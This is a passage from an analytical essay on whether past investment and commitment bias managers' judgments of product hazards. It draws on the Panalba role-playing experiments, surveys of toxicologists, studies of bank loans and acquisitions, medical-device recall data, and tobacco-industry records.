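| Studies finding harm | Epidemiologist | Manager | Gap in percentage points |
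| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 18% | 13 |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 33 |
| 3 | 88% | 47% | 41 |
| 4 | 97% | 64% | 33 |
| 5 | 99% | 78% | 21 |

After five studies their estimates are 21 points apart, further than after one but closer than after three. The manager always needs twice as many studies as the epidemiologist to reach the same estimate. If each would withdraw the solvent once harm seemed more likely than not, the epidemiologist would do so after the second study and the manager after the fourth. With one study a year and 50 deaths a year, that two-year delay would mean 100 more deaths if the solvent is harmful.

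The manager in this example is biased but eventually reaches the right conclusion, because every study points the same way. Real studies conflict, and Schultze's results suggest that people may judge favorable reports generously as well as unfavorable ones harshly. Suppose the manager gives half weight to studies that find harm and full weight to those that find none. Two equally strong studies, one of each kind, should cancel out and leave his estimate of the risk at 10 percent. Instead, he doubles his odds of harm after the first and divides them by four after the second, so his estimate falls to about 5 percent and he becomes more confident that the solvent is safe, even though the evidence was balanced.

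If the studies are weak, the manager may never learn the truth. Suppose the solvent is harmful, but a typical study has only a 60 percent chance of finding this, and would wrongly find harm in a harmless solvent 40 percent of the time. Each result changes the odds of harm by a factor of only 1.5. If six of ten studies find harm, the epidemiologist's estimate of the probability that the solvent is harmful rises from 10 to 20 percent. The manager counts the six unfavorable studies as three and weighs them against four favorable ones, so his estimate falls from 10 to 7 percent. More studies of the same quality would widen the gap between their estimates. The manager's estimate falls whenever fewer than two-thirds of the studies find harm, so a one-sided bias is most dangerous when a hazard is hard to detect, as slow-developing liver disease may be.

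None of the experiments shows that managers discount evidence by as much as half. A difference of less than half a point in ratings of a report doesn't convert into a Bayesian weight, and the real discount could be much smaller. It could also vary from study to study, but the example keeps it constant.

### From commercial failure to injury

The plane, the software projects, the two divisions and the valve could all lose money, but none of them was likely to hurt anyone. Applying the results to the solvent means assuming that a favorable opinion of a product's prospects extends to its safety. The participants in the valve study formed a view of the valve's profitability and then misread evidence on that same question. The managers who approved the solvent factory may never have had a view on liver disease. If so, they had no first impression of the hazard to preserve, unless their general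 liking for the solvent made the product seem safer.

One also has to assume that people treat evidence of harm to others much as they treat evidence of a loss. There are reasons to expect more bias about injuries. An overoptimistic sales forecast soon costs the firm money, while much of the harm from an underestimated hazard falls on users, and the economic models imply that people believe what is comfortable more readily when their mistakes do them little harm. A product manager can also read a market-share figure himself but may need a toxicologist to interpret a liver study, so he has more freedom to choose whom to trust. But the thought of killing someone may make him read the study more carefully than he would read a sales report. The experiments can't show which tendency is stronger, because none of them asked participants to make decisions that could kill someone.

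Bias would be easier to detect in estimates of hazards than in estimates of profits. Some optimism about a nearly finished project is justified, but the money spent on a solvent factory has no bearing on whether the solvent damages the liver. If people gave a lower estimate of the danger only because they read that the factory had cost $300 million rather than $3 million, that would be clear evidence of bias.

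Arkes and Hutzel describe a 1994 experiment in which students read about a psychiatrist who had released a patient. In one version the patient found a job and started a family, and in the other he stabbed a man. Students who read about the stabbing saw facts such as the patient's recent treatment for alcohol dependency as reasons against releasing him, while the other students saw the same facts as reasons in favor. The students had made no decision, so commitment can't explain the difference. But the result matters when researchers judge managers by comparing them with outsiders. Outsiders who know that a product's users died may think the early evidence was clearer than it was, so a fair comparison needs outsiders who see only what the managers knew at the time.

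## Role-playing experiments in which a board must decide on a deadly drug

In the 1970s, J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor who later co-wrote one of the failed replications of Staw's result, had students and executives play a company's board and decide whether to keep selling a drug that was killing people. He based the exercise on Panalba, an antibiotic that Upjohn had sold since 1957.

### Upjohn's defense of Panalba

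Panalba combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin, in a fixed ratio. After a 1962 law required drugs to be effective as well as safe, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Academy of Sciences to review drugs already on sale. All 30 experts on the panels for anti-infective drugs agreed that such combinations worked no better than their ingredients used separately and should be taken off the market.

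In *FDA and Panalba*, a news article in *Science*, Mintz (1969) reported the FDA's view of the risks. About one patient in five would have an allergic-type reaction to novobiocin, usually no worse than a rash. A smaller number suffered severe but temporary liver damage, and a few developed blood disorders. Upjohn had told the FDA of 12 deaths among Panalba users, and the agency thought adverse reactions to all drugs were greatly under-reported.

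In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found studies of Panalba that the company had sponsored in 1960 and earlier but had not submitted, though regulations required it. In one, a double-blind trial with 50 pneumonia patients, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Other studies showed that it put too little novobiocin into the blood to treat an infection, and sometimes none. Upjohn said the studies supported no valid conclusions. But according to an FDA official's affidavit, Upjohn's director of product research admitted in May that the company had good evidence for novobiocin and none for the combinations. If so, at least one senior person knew that a central claim for the drug was unproven, though his admission doesn't show how dangerous he thought the drug was.

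Upjohn and another manufacturer, Squibb, asked doctors to protest to the FDA, which received almost 3,500 letters, some in the companies' own words. Ten letters supported the FDA. Upjohn's president also met Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary whose department oversaw the agency. Finch then told the FDA to hold a hearing, which would have kept Panalba on sale for months, but he reversed himself the same day, soon after learning that a congressional investigator was about to see the files. Upjohn next went to court, and W. Wallace Kent, a federal judge in Kalamazoo, barred the FDA from stopping sales until it had dealt with the company's objections.

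The FDA issued its final order in September 1969, and the Sixth Circuit upheld it early the next year. According to the court's opinion, *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), Upjohn argued that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba, that patients had received more than 750 million doses, and that the prescription requirement protected the public. The court held that the drug's popularity could not replace the controlled studies the law required. Panalba left the US market in March 1970, but Upjohn kept selling it abroad.

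Panalba and its sister products brought in more than $30 million a year, so Upjohn had ample reason to fight regardless of what it had spent on developing them. Its managers may also have believed what they said. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) quotes a 1979 letter in which an Upjohn spokesman wrote that the company would fight again "because FDA was wrong" and pointed out that some thirty countries had approved the combination. The company's president cited new laboratory results in the drug's favor. By then the American case was long over, which makes purely tactical denial less likely, but Upjohn was still selling the drug abroad and had a reputation to protect.

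### Seven roles and five options

Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977) reported results from five years of the exercise. Nearly 2,000 people in ten countries took part, most of them management students and the rest executives on training courses. None had heard of Panalba. They met in groups of seven and had 45 minutes to reach a decision.

All participants read that scientists blamed Panalba for 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and that competitors sold equally good substitutes without serious side effects at about the same price. The drug provided 12 percent of Upjohn's U.S. gross income, and bad publicity was very unlikely to hurt the company's other products.

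Each player also received a description of a board member. The chairman had no view on the drug and had to get the group to a decision. The president, two years in the job, faced falling profits. A company lawyer had suggested that he seek an injunction from Judge Kent, and a lobbyist that he approach Finch. An executive vice president and a marketing consultant from the Upjohn family owned stock but had no stated opinion. The other three favored Panalba. The vice chairman had been president when Upjohn launched it, and a vice president thought that 13 years of use by doctors proved it had some value. The third, a stockholder who was also a doctor, had prescribed it for years and seen nothing wrong.

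The board had five options. Armstrong invented cost estimates for each to make the conflict between the company and its customers obvious. The customers' losses were uncompensated deaths and illnesses.

| Option (losses in millions of dollars) | Stockholders | Customers | Employees | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall the drug immediately | 20.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Stop production but sell existing stock | 13.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 | 28.4 |
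| Stop promotion but supply doctors who ask | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 30.0 |
| Keep marketing until the ban | 11.0 | 19.6 | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Keep marketing and act to prevent the ban | 4.0 | 33.8 | 0.2 | 38.0 |

Compared with an immediate recall, preventing the ban saves stockholders $16.0 million and employees $1.8 million, but it costs customers $33.8 million. All parties together end up $16.0 million worse off.

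In the control version, players got no instruction about whose interests the board should serve. None of the 57 control groups recalled the drug, and 79 percent chose to prevent the ban, as Upjohn had. The rest chose one of the three options in between. Armstrong found no significant differences by age or nationality.

He also described the case and Upjohn's decision to 71 faculty members, managers and students who played no role. Of these, 97 percent called the decision socially irresponsible, and only 2 percent said they would have made it as chairman. That is far below the 79 percent in the role-playing experiment, but the two groups differed in several ways. The respondents answered alone, without hearing from three supporters of the drug, and faced no consequences for giving the more admirable answer.

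### Changing whom the board serves

Armstrong tried three other versions. In the first, players read that the board had resolved in 1950 to maximize profits for stockholders, and they saw only the stockholders' losses. In the second, the resolution was to consider everyone with a stake in the company, including employees, customers and suppliers, and players saw the losses to every group in the table. In the third, which he called a democratic board, representatives of employees, consumers, suppliers and the local community replaced four of the seven members, and players again saw all the losses.

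| Version | Groups | Acted to prevent the ban | Chose an option in between | Recalled the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Board serves stockholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Board serves all stakeholders | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Democratic board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Telling players to serve stockholders made no difference, probably because they already assumed that a board should. Yet before the exercise, 76 percent of 268 participants had said that as managers they would serve all stakeholders. Afterwards, players in control groups rated their own conduct almost a point closer to the stockholder role on a five-point scale, so they evidently saw that they had not acted as they said they would.

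Of the 116 stakeholder groups, 22 percent acted to prevent the ban. That is a large improvement, but only 21 percent recalled the drug, and most chose a compromise that left some of it on sale for a while.

The harm figures alone didn't help. The 24 control groups that saw the losses to everyone, including customers, chose somewhat worse options than the 30 that saw only the stockholders' losses, though the difference could be due to chance. Armstrong had expected the fuller figures to make players more careful. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, people who thought they were giving a stranger electric shocks were more likely to stop if they could hear him or were in the same room. The stakeholder resolution alone didn't work either. Players seem to have acted on the harm only when they had both a figure for it and a duty to the people who suffered it.

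Armstrong tested so few groups that he could easily have missed a modest benefit from the harm figures. Every player had also already read about the deaths, so the figures only put a monetary value on harm they knew about.

The democratic board is also a less clean test than the stakeholder resolution. It removed the vice chairman and the vice president, two of the three members who favored Panalba, and added a consumer representative who accepted the evidence against it. Anyone would expect such a board to cast fewer votes for blocking the FDA. The resolution kept all seven original roles, yet almost the same share of groups tried to prevent the ban as under the democratic board. The drug's three supporters may have swayed the control groups, but groups that included all three could still decide differently.

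### Role pressure or dissonance

Armstrong attributed the results to role pressure. In his view, people who accept that a director's duty is to stockholders will harm others in carrying it out, much as Milgram's participants obeyed the experimenter. This explanation doesn't require anyone to change their mind about the drug. *The Panalba Role Playing Case* (Armstrong, 2004) describes a teaching version, also meant to let people examine how a role can lead them to act irresponsibly.

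Some players behaved as Festinger would have predicted. They often seemed troubled by their decision, and some misinterpreted the information in ways that made the harm look smaller. Others said they were only following their role, which is a way of adding a justification. But Armstrong mentions this behavior only in passing and doesn't report how many players misread the facts, or whether they did so before or after deciding. He also didn't ask anyone to estimate the number of deaths.

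The misreadings also have simpler explanations. A person playing the doctor would say that Panalba seemed safe because that was in his role description, and a player who wanted to win the vote had a reason to play down the deaths whatever he privately thought. Role-playing may not produce real discomfort, either. Armstrong cites two studies in which people pretended to be about to receive an electric shock. Their questionnaire answers resembled those of people who really expected one, but their physical reactions did not.

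The exercise can't show a sunk-cost effect, because every group had the same product with the same history and the briefing didn't include Upjohn's development costs. For the stockholders, preventing the ban is also the best financial choice whatever the company has already spent, as is keeping the profitable solvent factory open, so from their point of view it isn't escalation.

The stakeholder resolution left the vice chairman's responsibility for launching the drug unchanged, so past commitment can't explain why the share of groups that tried to prevent the ban fell from 79 to 23 percent. Past commitment could still have contributed to the original 79 percent. A researcher could test this by making the vice chairman a newcomer in half the groups or varying the development cost, and asking each player for a private estimate of the deaths before the discussion and after the vote.

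Most groups chose what Upjohn chose, which Armstrong took as support for role-playing as a method of prediction. This support is weak because Armstrong had given the players the company's actual strategy. The president's role description included the plans to approach Judge Kent and Finch, and the vice president's included the appeal to doctors.

People can also doubt the evidence without any commitment to the drug. In 1979 the magazine *Directors and Boards* printed the case with invented names and asked readers what they would do. One of the few who replied, a lawyer who was not playing a role, would have kept marketing the drug until the ban. He dismissed the case against it as an "ad hoc 'say so'" and thought that a company trying to prevent the ban would be acting responsibly. These opinions more likely came from his general views about business and government, which he set out at length,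 than from dissonance, though people might have blamed dissonance if an Upjohn director had expressed them.

### Unethical choices and product recalls

Street, Robertson and Geiger (1997), in *Ethical decision making*, proposed that people in an escalation situation are more likely to choose an unethical option. An experiment published in 2006 tested this idea with 155 undergraduate business majors, using a computerized investment task. Students exposed to an escalation situation were more likely to choose the unethical option, as were those who tended to believe that outside forces control what happens to them. Gender and a manipulative personality had no detectable effect.

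This result makes it more plausible that escalation can lead to harm as well as waste. But escalation situations usually combine past spending with bad news and a chance to recover the loss, so it is hard to attribute the result to past spending alone. Like Staw's experiment, this experiment also measured what the students chose, which doesn't show what they believed.

*The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) reports an experiment with managers who make real decisions about dangerous products. The participants were 167 managers at a large medical-device company, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 614 people recruited online. Ball writes in The Conversation that firms issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily, which leaves managers a great deal of discretion.

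Managers were less likely to recall a device if a physician could detect the defect before using it. In Today's Medical Developments (2018), Ball says that managers seem to trust physicians to screen out defects, and so think patients are safer. A second study, with 372 people recruited online, supported this interpretation. Expected harm to patients and the expected cost of a recall both helped explain why a recall was less likely when physicians could detect the defect, and harm mattered more than cost.

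In this respect the results differ from Armstrong's, where information about harm had little effect by itself. One reason may be that Ball's participants were not playing directors whose company stood to lose a profitable product. If people do act on their estimate of harm, it matters whether that estimate is right. Relying on physicians is reasonable when they can spot the fault, but it can also reassure a manager who does not know how often they do. Upjohn made a similar argument when it told the court that prescriptions protected the public, but the doctors it was relying on were still prescribing Panalba.

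Managers were more likely to recall a device when they understood the root cause of the defect, partly because understanding it changed how much they expected a recall to cost. A solvent manufacturer that doesn't know how its product damages the liver might therefore hesitate longer to recall it than one that has traced the damage to a single ingredient, even if both expect the same number of deaths.

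Medical Xpress (2018) reports that managers who relied on intuition were also swayed by factors unrelated to the defect, namely their gender, their work experience and how they saw their firm's relationship with the FDA. None of the effects that Ball and colleagues report concerns money already spent on a device, so managers could show all of them even with a product that had cost almost nothing to develop.

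## Surveys and field data from industry

Unlike the people who played Upjohn's board, people who work for chemical companies have real products to lose. Several research teams have asked them how dangerous they think chemicals are. Other teams have used company records to see whether firms hold on longer to investments that cost them more.

### How industry toxicologists and managers rate chemicals

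In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the survey by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports an "affiliation bias": toxicologists employed by industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Among industry toxicologists, 22 percent agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can be expected to cause it in humans, compared with 48.9 percent of academics and 52.7 percent of government employees.

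In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) put similar questions to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, of whom 312 replied. The gap between industry and university respondents on the cancer question was much smaller, and with roughly 116 respondents from industry and 82 from universities, it could easily be due to chance. The answers are more interesting when compared with those to a broader question about animal tests.

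| Share who agreed | Industry | Government | Universities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 51.7% | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | 29.7% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

Industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests more than academics did, but they trusted them less than academics did when a test had found that a chemical causes cancer. The American survey found the same reversal. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, since industry toxicologists would prefer results that clear a product.

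Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing, so another possible explanation is that they knew its faults better. Animal cancer studies use very high doses, and 85.5 percent of all British respondents agreed that these studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at such doses. Government toxicologists, who have no product to defend, also had less confidence in the cancer findings than in animal tests generally.

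Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, gave a similar survey to 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers rated most chemical risks as quite small, lower than British toxicologists did and far lower than members of the Canadian public did. But their views were close to those of toxicologists in industry and government, and differed mainly from those of academics. If a stake in chemicals had lowered the managers' estimates, we would expect them to differ from government toxicologists too. Nineteen managers from one company are too few to settle the matter, and the survey covered chemicals in general, so it could have missed bias about the products a manager's own factory makes.

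For six of the 29 hazards listed in the British data, academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk. The six included prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, but also alcoholic drinks and suntanning. A toxicologist has little reason to play down the risk of suntanning to defend an employer's products, so the people who work in industry may just be less easily alarmed.

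Slovic and his co-authors showed the 312 experts results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight experts matched the official American panel's judgment on all four. Festinger expected beliefs to change most easily where facts are ambiguous, and toxicology results are evidently ambiguous even to people who evaluate such studies for a living.

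### The selection problem

All these comparisons are hard to interpret, mainly because people choose their jobs. Someone who thinks chemicals are mostly harmless is more likely to work for a company that makes them, so a difference in views between people in industry and everyone else doesn't show that working in industry changed anyone's mind.

Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the American one, without anyone changing an opinion. Suppose that 1,000 toxicologists finish their training, and 400 of them think that animal cancer findings apply to humans. Of these 400, 88 take jobs in industry, as do 312 of the 600 who doubt that the findings apply. Then 88 of the 400 toxicologists in industry (22 percent) accept the animal findings, compared with 312 of the 600 who work elsewhere (52 percent). Those are almost exactly the American figures.

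The gap can widen if toxicologists who come to think a product is dangerous resign or move to a university. Firms may widen it further by promoting colleagues who are more reassuring about the product's risks.

The groups also differ in other ways. Women made up 38.1 percent of the academics but only 22.9 percent of the industry toxicologists, and Slovic and colleagues found that women rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did. Academics also did more research and less testing. The researchers concluded that the effects of affiliation are real but that nobody yet knows what causes them. Adjusting for sex and experience would help a little, but it wouldn't remove differences in temperament or politics that lead people to different employers.

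A better design would be to ask people for their estimates before they take the job, after some years in it, and after they leave. Researchers could then compare each person's answers over time, and someone who was already optimistic would count as evidence of change only if they became more optimistic. None of the surveys of toxicologists or managers did this, but researchers have done something close to it with smokers.

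### Smokers who quit and relapse

*Patterns of cognitive dissonance-reducing beliefs among smokers* (Fotuhi, Fong and colleagues, 2012) used telephone surveys of nationally representative samples of adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. Interviewers questioned the same people in three rounds between October 2002 and December 2004 about two kinds of belief that can justify smoking. Functional beliefs are about its benefits, such as that it calms the nerves. Risk-minimizing beliefs play down its dangers, for example by holding that the medical evidence is exaggerated.

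Smokers who never quit during the study held these beliefs most strongly. That finding has the same weakness as the surveys of toxicologists, because people who think smoking is safe have less reason to quit. Changes within individuals are more informative, because a fixed trait such as optimism can't explain them. Smokers held the beliefs less strongly after they quit, and the beliefs returned when they relapsed.

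A change in belief could still come before the change in behavior. A man whose brother gets lung cancer may decide that smoking is more dangerous than he had thought, so he quits, then starts again a year later when the fear has faded. His beliefs and behavior would change together, as Festinger predicted, even though the beliefs caused the behavior. The rounds of interviews were too far apart to show which changed first. Some functional beliefs may also be accurate reports of experience, since a cigarette does calm a smoker who is craving one.

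After a relapse, smokers' functional beliefs, about the usefulness of smoking, returned more strongly than their risk-minimizing beliefs, which are the kind that matters for a hazardous product. If managers behaved like these smokers, someone who went back to running the solvent business would exaggerate the solvent's usefulness more than he played down the liver deaths. But a smoker is addicted and endangers mainly himself, while a manager has a salary to lose and endangers other people, so the study is more useful as a model of how to measure beliefs than as a guide to what managers believe.

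### New bankers and old loans

Researchers can study commitment at banks without interviewing anyone. When a borrower falls behind, the bank records a provision, an estimate of how much it expects to lose, and may later write the loan off. The executives who approved the loan have a reason to delay both steps.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected banks to acknowledge problem loans after senior managers left, and executive turnover did predict both provisions and write-offs. Neither predicted turnover, so the pattern wasn't simply due to executives leaving after banks admitted losses. This is evidence of the responsibility effect in real companies, and better evidence than Staw's original role-play, which others have struggled to repeat.

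It still doesn't show that the departing bankers were biased. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, point out that rational people with different initial opinions would behave in the same way. Suppose the banker who approved a loan thought the borrower 90 percent likely to repay, and her successor would have said 70 percent. Both then see bad news that is four times as likely if the borrower will default as if the borrower will repay. By Bayes' rule, the first banker's estimate falls to 69 percent and the successor's to 37 percent. Only the successor writes the loan off, yet both have interpreted the news correctly. This is selection again, since the people who approve loans are the ones who think well of the borrowers.

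A new executive may also want to record losses early, while people can still blame the predecessor. Or the board may have replaced the executive as part of a plan to clean up the bank. Reassigning loans on a fixed schedule would avoid the last problem, because the schedule wouldn't depend on the board's plans.

Camerer and Weber found only four field studies with many observations that reported harmful escalation. They thought differing opinions could explain the results of the bank study, a study of supervisors rating employees they had hired themselves, and a study of entrepreneurs who had founded their firms instead of buying them. They reanalyzed the data from the fourth, in which Staw and Ha Hoang found that professional basketball teams gave too much playing time to players they had picked early in the annual draft of new recruits.

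Players drafted early might get more playing time because they are better in ways their statistics don't capture. Camerer and Weber therefore predicted each player's performance from his record and his place in the draft, then tested whether his draft place still affected his playing time after controlling for that prediction. The effect shrank by about half, though they had expected it to vanish. Being picked one place earlier added about 14 minutes to a player's total playing time in his second season, falling to about 2 by his fifth, and the effect was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

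Coaches see how a player performs every night, yet the effect of the original choice seems to have lasted two seasons. A firm whose product causes a disease that develops slowly gets far less feedback, so any effect of commitment might last longer. Camerer and Weber caution that the same result would appear if teams started out too optimistic or were slow to revise their opinions.

### Acquisitions that cost more by chance

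The same problem arises with past spending. Firms pay more for businesses they think are more valuable, so a firm that owns an expensive business may keep it because of its original high opinion, not because of the money spent. To isolate the effect of the money, a researcher needs cases where the cost changed after the firm had committed, for reasons unrelated to the business.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines company takeovers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so the cost can change between signing and closing. Suppose two companies each agree to pay 10 million shares, worth $10 apiece, for similar businesses. Before the first deal closes, a rise in the whole stock market lifts the buyer's shares to $10.80. The market doesn't move before the second deal closes. The first buyer has paid $108 million and the second $100 million, although both thought $100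 million was a good price when they signed. If sunk costs don't matter, both should be equally likely to sell the business later.

Guenzel collected the terms of 279 American acquisitions that the buyers later sold off, and matched them with similar acquisitions that the buyers had not sold. The median price was $99 million, and an average of 105 days passed between signing and completion. He used only the part of the price change over those days that came from movements in the overall market, and compared deals from the same year.

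Buyers who happened to pay more were slower to sell. Guenzel compared a deal a quarter of the way up the range of these chance cost changes with one three-quarters of the way up. The extra cost, slightly more than 1 percent of the buyer's own stock market value, reduced the rate at which buyers sold the business by 8 to 9 percent.

A rising market might make firms keep acquisitions for other reasons, such as better business conditions. Guenzel tested this by looking at market movements after completion, when the price could no longer change, and at deals in which the contract fixed the price in dollars. Market movements did not predict whether the buyer later sold the business in either case. Few buyers withdrew from deals after the market rose, so doubtful buyers dropping out as the price went up probably doesn't explain the results.

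This is the strongest evidence that a sunk-cost effect occurs in large firms as well as in the laboratory. The effect was 30 to 50 percent smaller after the chief executive who made the acquisition had left, which Guenzel takes as a sign that the reluctance is mainly that person's. But at least half the effect remained under successors, who had no decision of their own to justify. That fits Arkes and Blumer's idea that people dislike waste whoever caused it. Replacing the executive who built the solvent factory might therefore solve only part of the problem.

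The results are less informative about what executives believed. Guenzel thinks that executives find it painful to give up a costly acquisition, or that they expect their boards to take the sunk cost into account. Neither explanation requires anyone to be mistaken about what the business is worth. He didn't measure what executives thought of their acquisitions, so some may have persuaded themselves that the more expensive ones were better.

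As far as the data show, none of these businesses was being sold because it was dangerous. Selling a business also differs from closing it. If the solvent firm sold its factory to a rival that kept making the solvent, Guenzel would count this as giving up the investment, but users would be just as exposed as before. The chance differences in cost were also small, at around 1 percent of the buyer's value, whereas a factory could account for most of what a firm owns. Whether the effect grows in proportion is unknown.

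### How long firms take to recall products

Data on recalls are more relevant, because the firms involved knew or suspected that a product could hurt people. Medical-device makers start nearly all device recalls voluntarily, so they largely decide how long to wait between discovering a defect and recalling the device.

In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, Ketchen, Ball, Mukherjee and Darby (2023) studied 2,144 recalls by 50 listed medical device makers between 2002 and 2015. Firms whose chief executives owned more stock took longer to recall products. A stake 2 percentage points larger was associated with a further 26 days before the recall, and recalls for severe defects were slower, according to *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. If a product kills 50 users a year, a 26-day delay means three or four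 more deaths.

Shares are a stake in a firm's future rather than a sunk cost. A chief executive with many shares loses money if a recall lowers their price, so self-interest is enough to explain the delay. The executive might instead have sincerely believed that the defect was minor, as Bénabou's model predicts for people who hold a lot of an asset when bad news arrives. In the Gies College of Business's account of the research (2023), Mukherjee allowed for both explanations, saying that such firms may leave dangerous devices on the market "intentionally or unintentionally".

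Shareholdings aren't randomly assigned either. Founders tend to own more of their companies than hired executives do, and they may also be more attached to the products or run firms with fewer staff to investigate a defect. Severe recalls could be slow because firms fear a larger fall in the share price, but a serious defect may also take longer to understand.

In *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022) studied 125 listed firms that appointed 307 new chief executives and made 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were 77 percent more frequent early in a chief executive's time in office than later. Ball attributes the difference to new chief executives being able to blame a bad product on their predecessor, an excuse they lose as the years pass. He gave the example of Peloton, whose co-founder and long-serving chief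 executive hesitated to recall its hazardous treadmills.

The pattern resembles the one in the California banks and has the same possible explanations. New chief executives may judge old products more honestly because they didn't approve them, which would support self-justification. They may judge the products no differently but find it easier to admit the problem. They may also order a review that uncovers defects nobody had noticed, or inherit a firm whose products were already failing, which could be why it changed its chief executive. Recall counts can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show when anyone in the firm first recognized the danger.

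Neither study relates recalls to the money a firm had already spent on the product. The evidence that sunk cost delays withdrawal comes from businesses that weren't known to be dangerous, and the evidence on dangerous products concerns shares and tenure.

### Three measurements that nobody has combined

No published study appears to have measured, in the same managers, what they had invested in a product, how risky they privately thought it was, and whether they withdrew it. A researcher would need all three measurements to find out whether investment leads managers to underestimate a hazard and so to keep selling the product.

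| Evidence | Past investment | Private estimate of risk | Decision to withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicologists and chemical managers | Employer or profession only | General attitudes, as told to researchers | Not measured |
| Smokers | Their own smoking, with no money invested in a product | Beliefs, as told to interviewers | Quitting |
| California banks | Whether executives had changed | Provisions in the bank's accounts | Writing off loans |
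| Guenzel's acquisitions | Chance changes in cost | Not measured | Selling the business |
| Recalls | Chief executive's shares or tenure | Not measured | Recalling the product |

Bank provisions are the closest thing to a record of the decision-makers' own estimates, but executives know that regulators and investors will read them. Only the interviews with smokers covered both the beliefs and the behavior of the same people.

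The order of events matters as much as the measurements. Suppose a firm with $240 million sunk in a solvent factory keeps selling the solvent, and its managers privately estimate that it kills 10 people a year, while outsiders with the same data estimate 50. The spending may have lowered the managers' estimate, and the low estimate may have kept the product on sale. Or the managers may have thought little of such dangers from the start, and built a large factory for that reason. Or they may have kept selling because they couldn't bear to waste the factory, and lowered their estimate afterwards. An independent risk assessment could change the outcome in the first two cases if the managers believed it, but it might do nothing in the third, as Arkes and Hutzel's first experiment suggests.

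A researcher could ask managers for confidential estimates of a hazard before a plant is built, after it opens and after each new study of the hazard, and ask toxicologists with no stake in the plant to make estimates from the same evidence. Chance changes in construction costs could then provide random variation in how much each firm had invested, as stock market movements did in Guenzel's study. Few firms would agree to this, because a court could later see the managers' estimates.

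## Company records: cigarettes, the Ford Pinto, the Dalkon Shield and CFCs

Lawsuits sometimes bring out memos in which a firm's staff discussed a hazard without expecting outsiders to read them, evidence that a survey of managers could not provide. Memos, testimony or first-hand accounts are available for cigarettes, the Ford Pinto, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer. Researchers can use these records to compare what people inside a firm thought with what it told the public, and to ask what was at stake, who had made the original decision and what finally ended the policy.

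### How to tell belief from concealment

A manager who knowingly hides a hazard will usually behave differently from one who believes his own denial. Several kinds of evidence help to tell them apart, though each can mislead.

- Confidential writing. A private estimate far above the public one points to concealment, but only if the same person stands behind both. A chemist's memo doesn't show what the president thought.
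- Private conduct. Using the product at home is a sign of belief, as it would be for the solvent managers, unless the employer expects it.
- Treatment of information. Burning a file suggests that someone thought it damaging, though he may have feared how a court would read it and still have thought the product harmless.
- Spending. A firm that quietly pays to remove a danger it denies probably takes the danger seriously. It may also just be insuring itself against being wrong.
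- Statements made after denial has stopped paying. Someone who has left the firm and still calls the product safe has lost one reason to lie, but may have a reputation to defend.

Court files can make concealment look more common than it is. Suppose 100 firms learn that a product may be dangerous, and that managers at 80 of them sincerely doubt it while those at the other 20 know it is and hide it. If lawyers open the files of 8 of the sincere firms and 10 of the deceitful ones, 56 percent of the firms historians can study will have concealed the danger, compared with 20 percent of all the firms. A firm that withdraws its product at the first warning may never appear in the court files.

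Memoirs and testimony have the opposite fault, because people tend to explain their past actions in a flattering way. Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer than they were.

### Cigarettes

Cigarette companies had been selling their product for decades when research linking it to lung cancer reached the popular press in the early 1950s. On December 14, 1953, the heads of most of the big American firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed that they faced a crisis. Trinity College's *Fake News*, a web page that draws on the historian Allan Brandt, describes what followed. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton drew up a plan to cast doubt on any finding that linked smoking to cancer, and proposed an industry group that would appear to sponsor research. In January 1954 the companies placed a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in 448 newspapers.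 They said they believed their products did no harm and promised to pay for research.

Scientists at two of the companies were meanwhile reaching less comfortable conclusions.

| | Written inside the company | Told to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R.J. Reynolds | In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 another chemist, Alan Rodgman, saw a "distinct possibility" that compounds in smoke would cause cancer in human airways. | In 1963 the company assured a schoolteacher that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease. |
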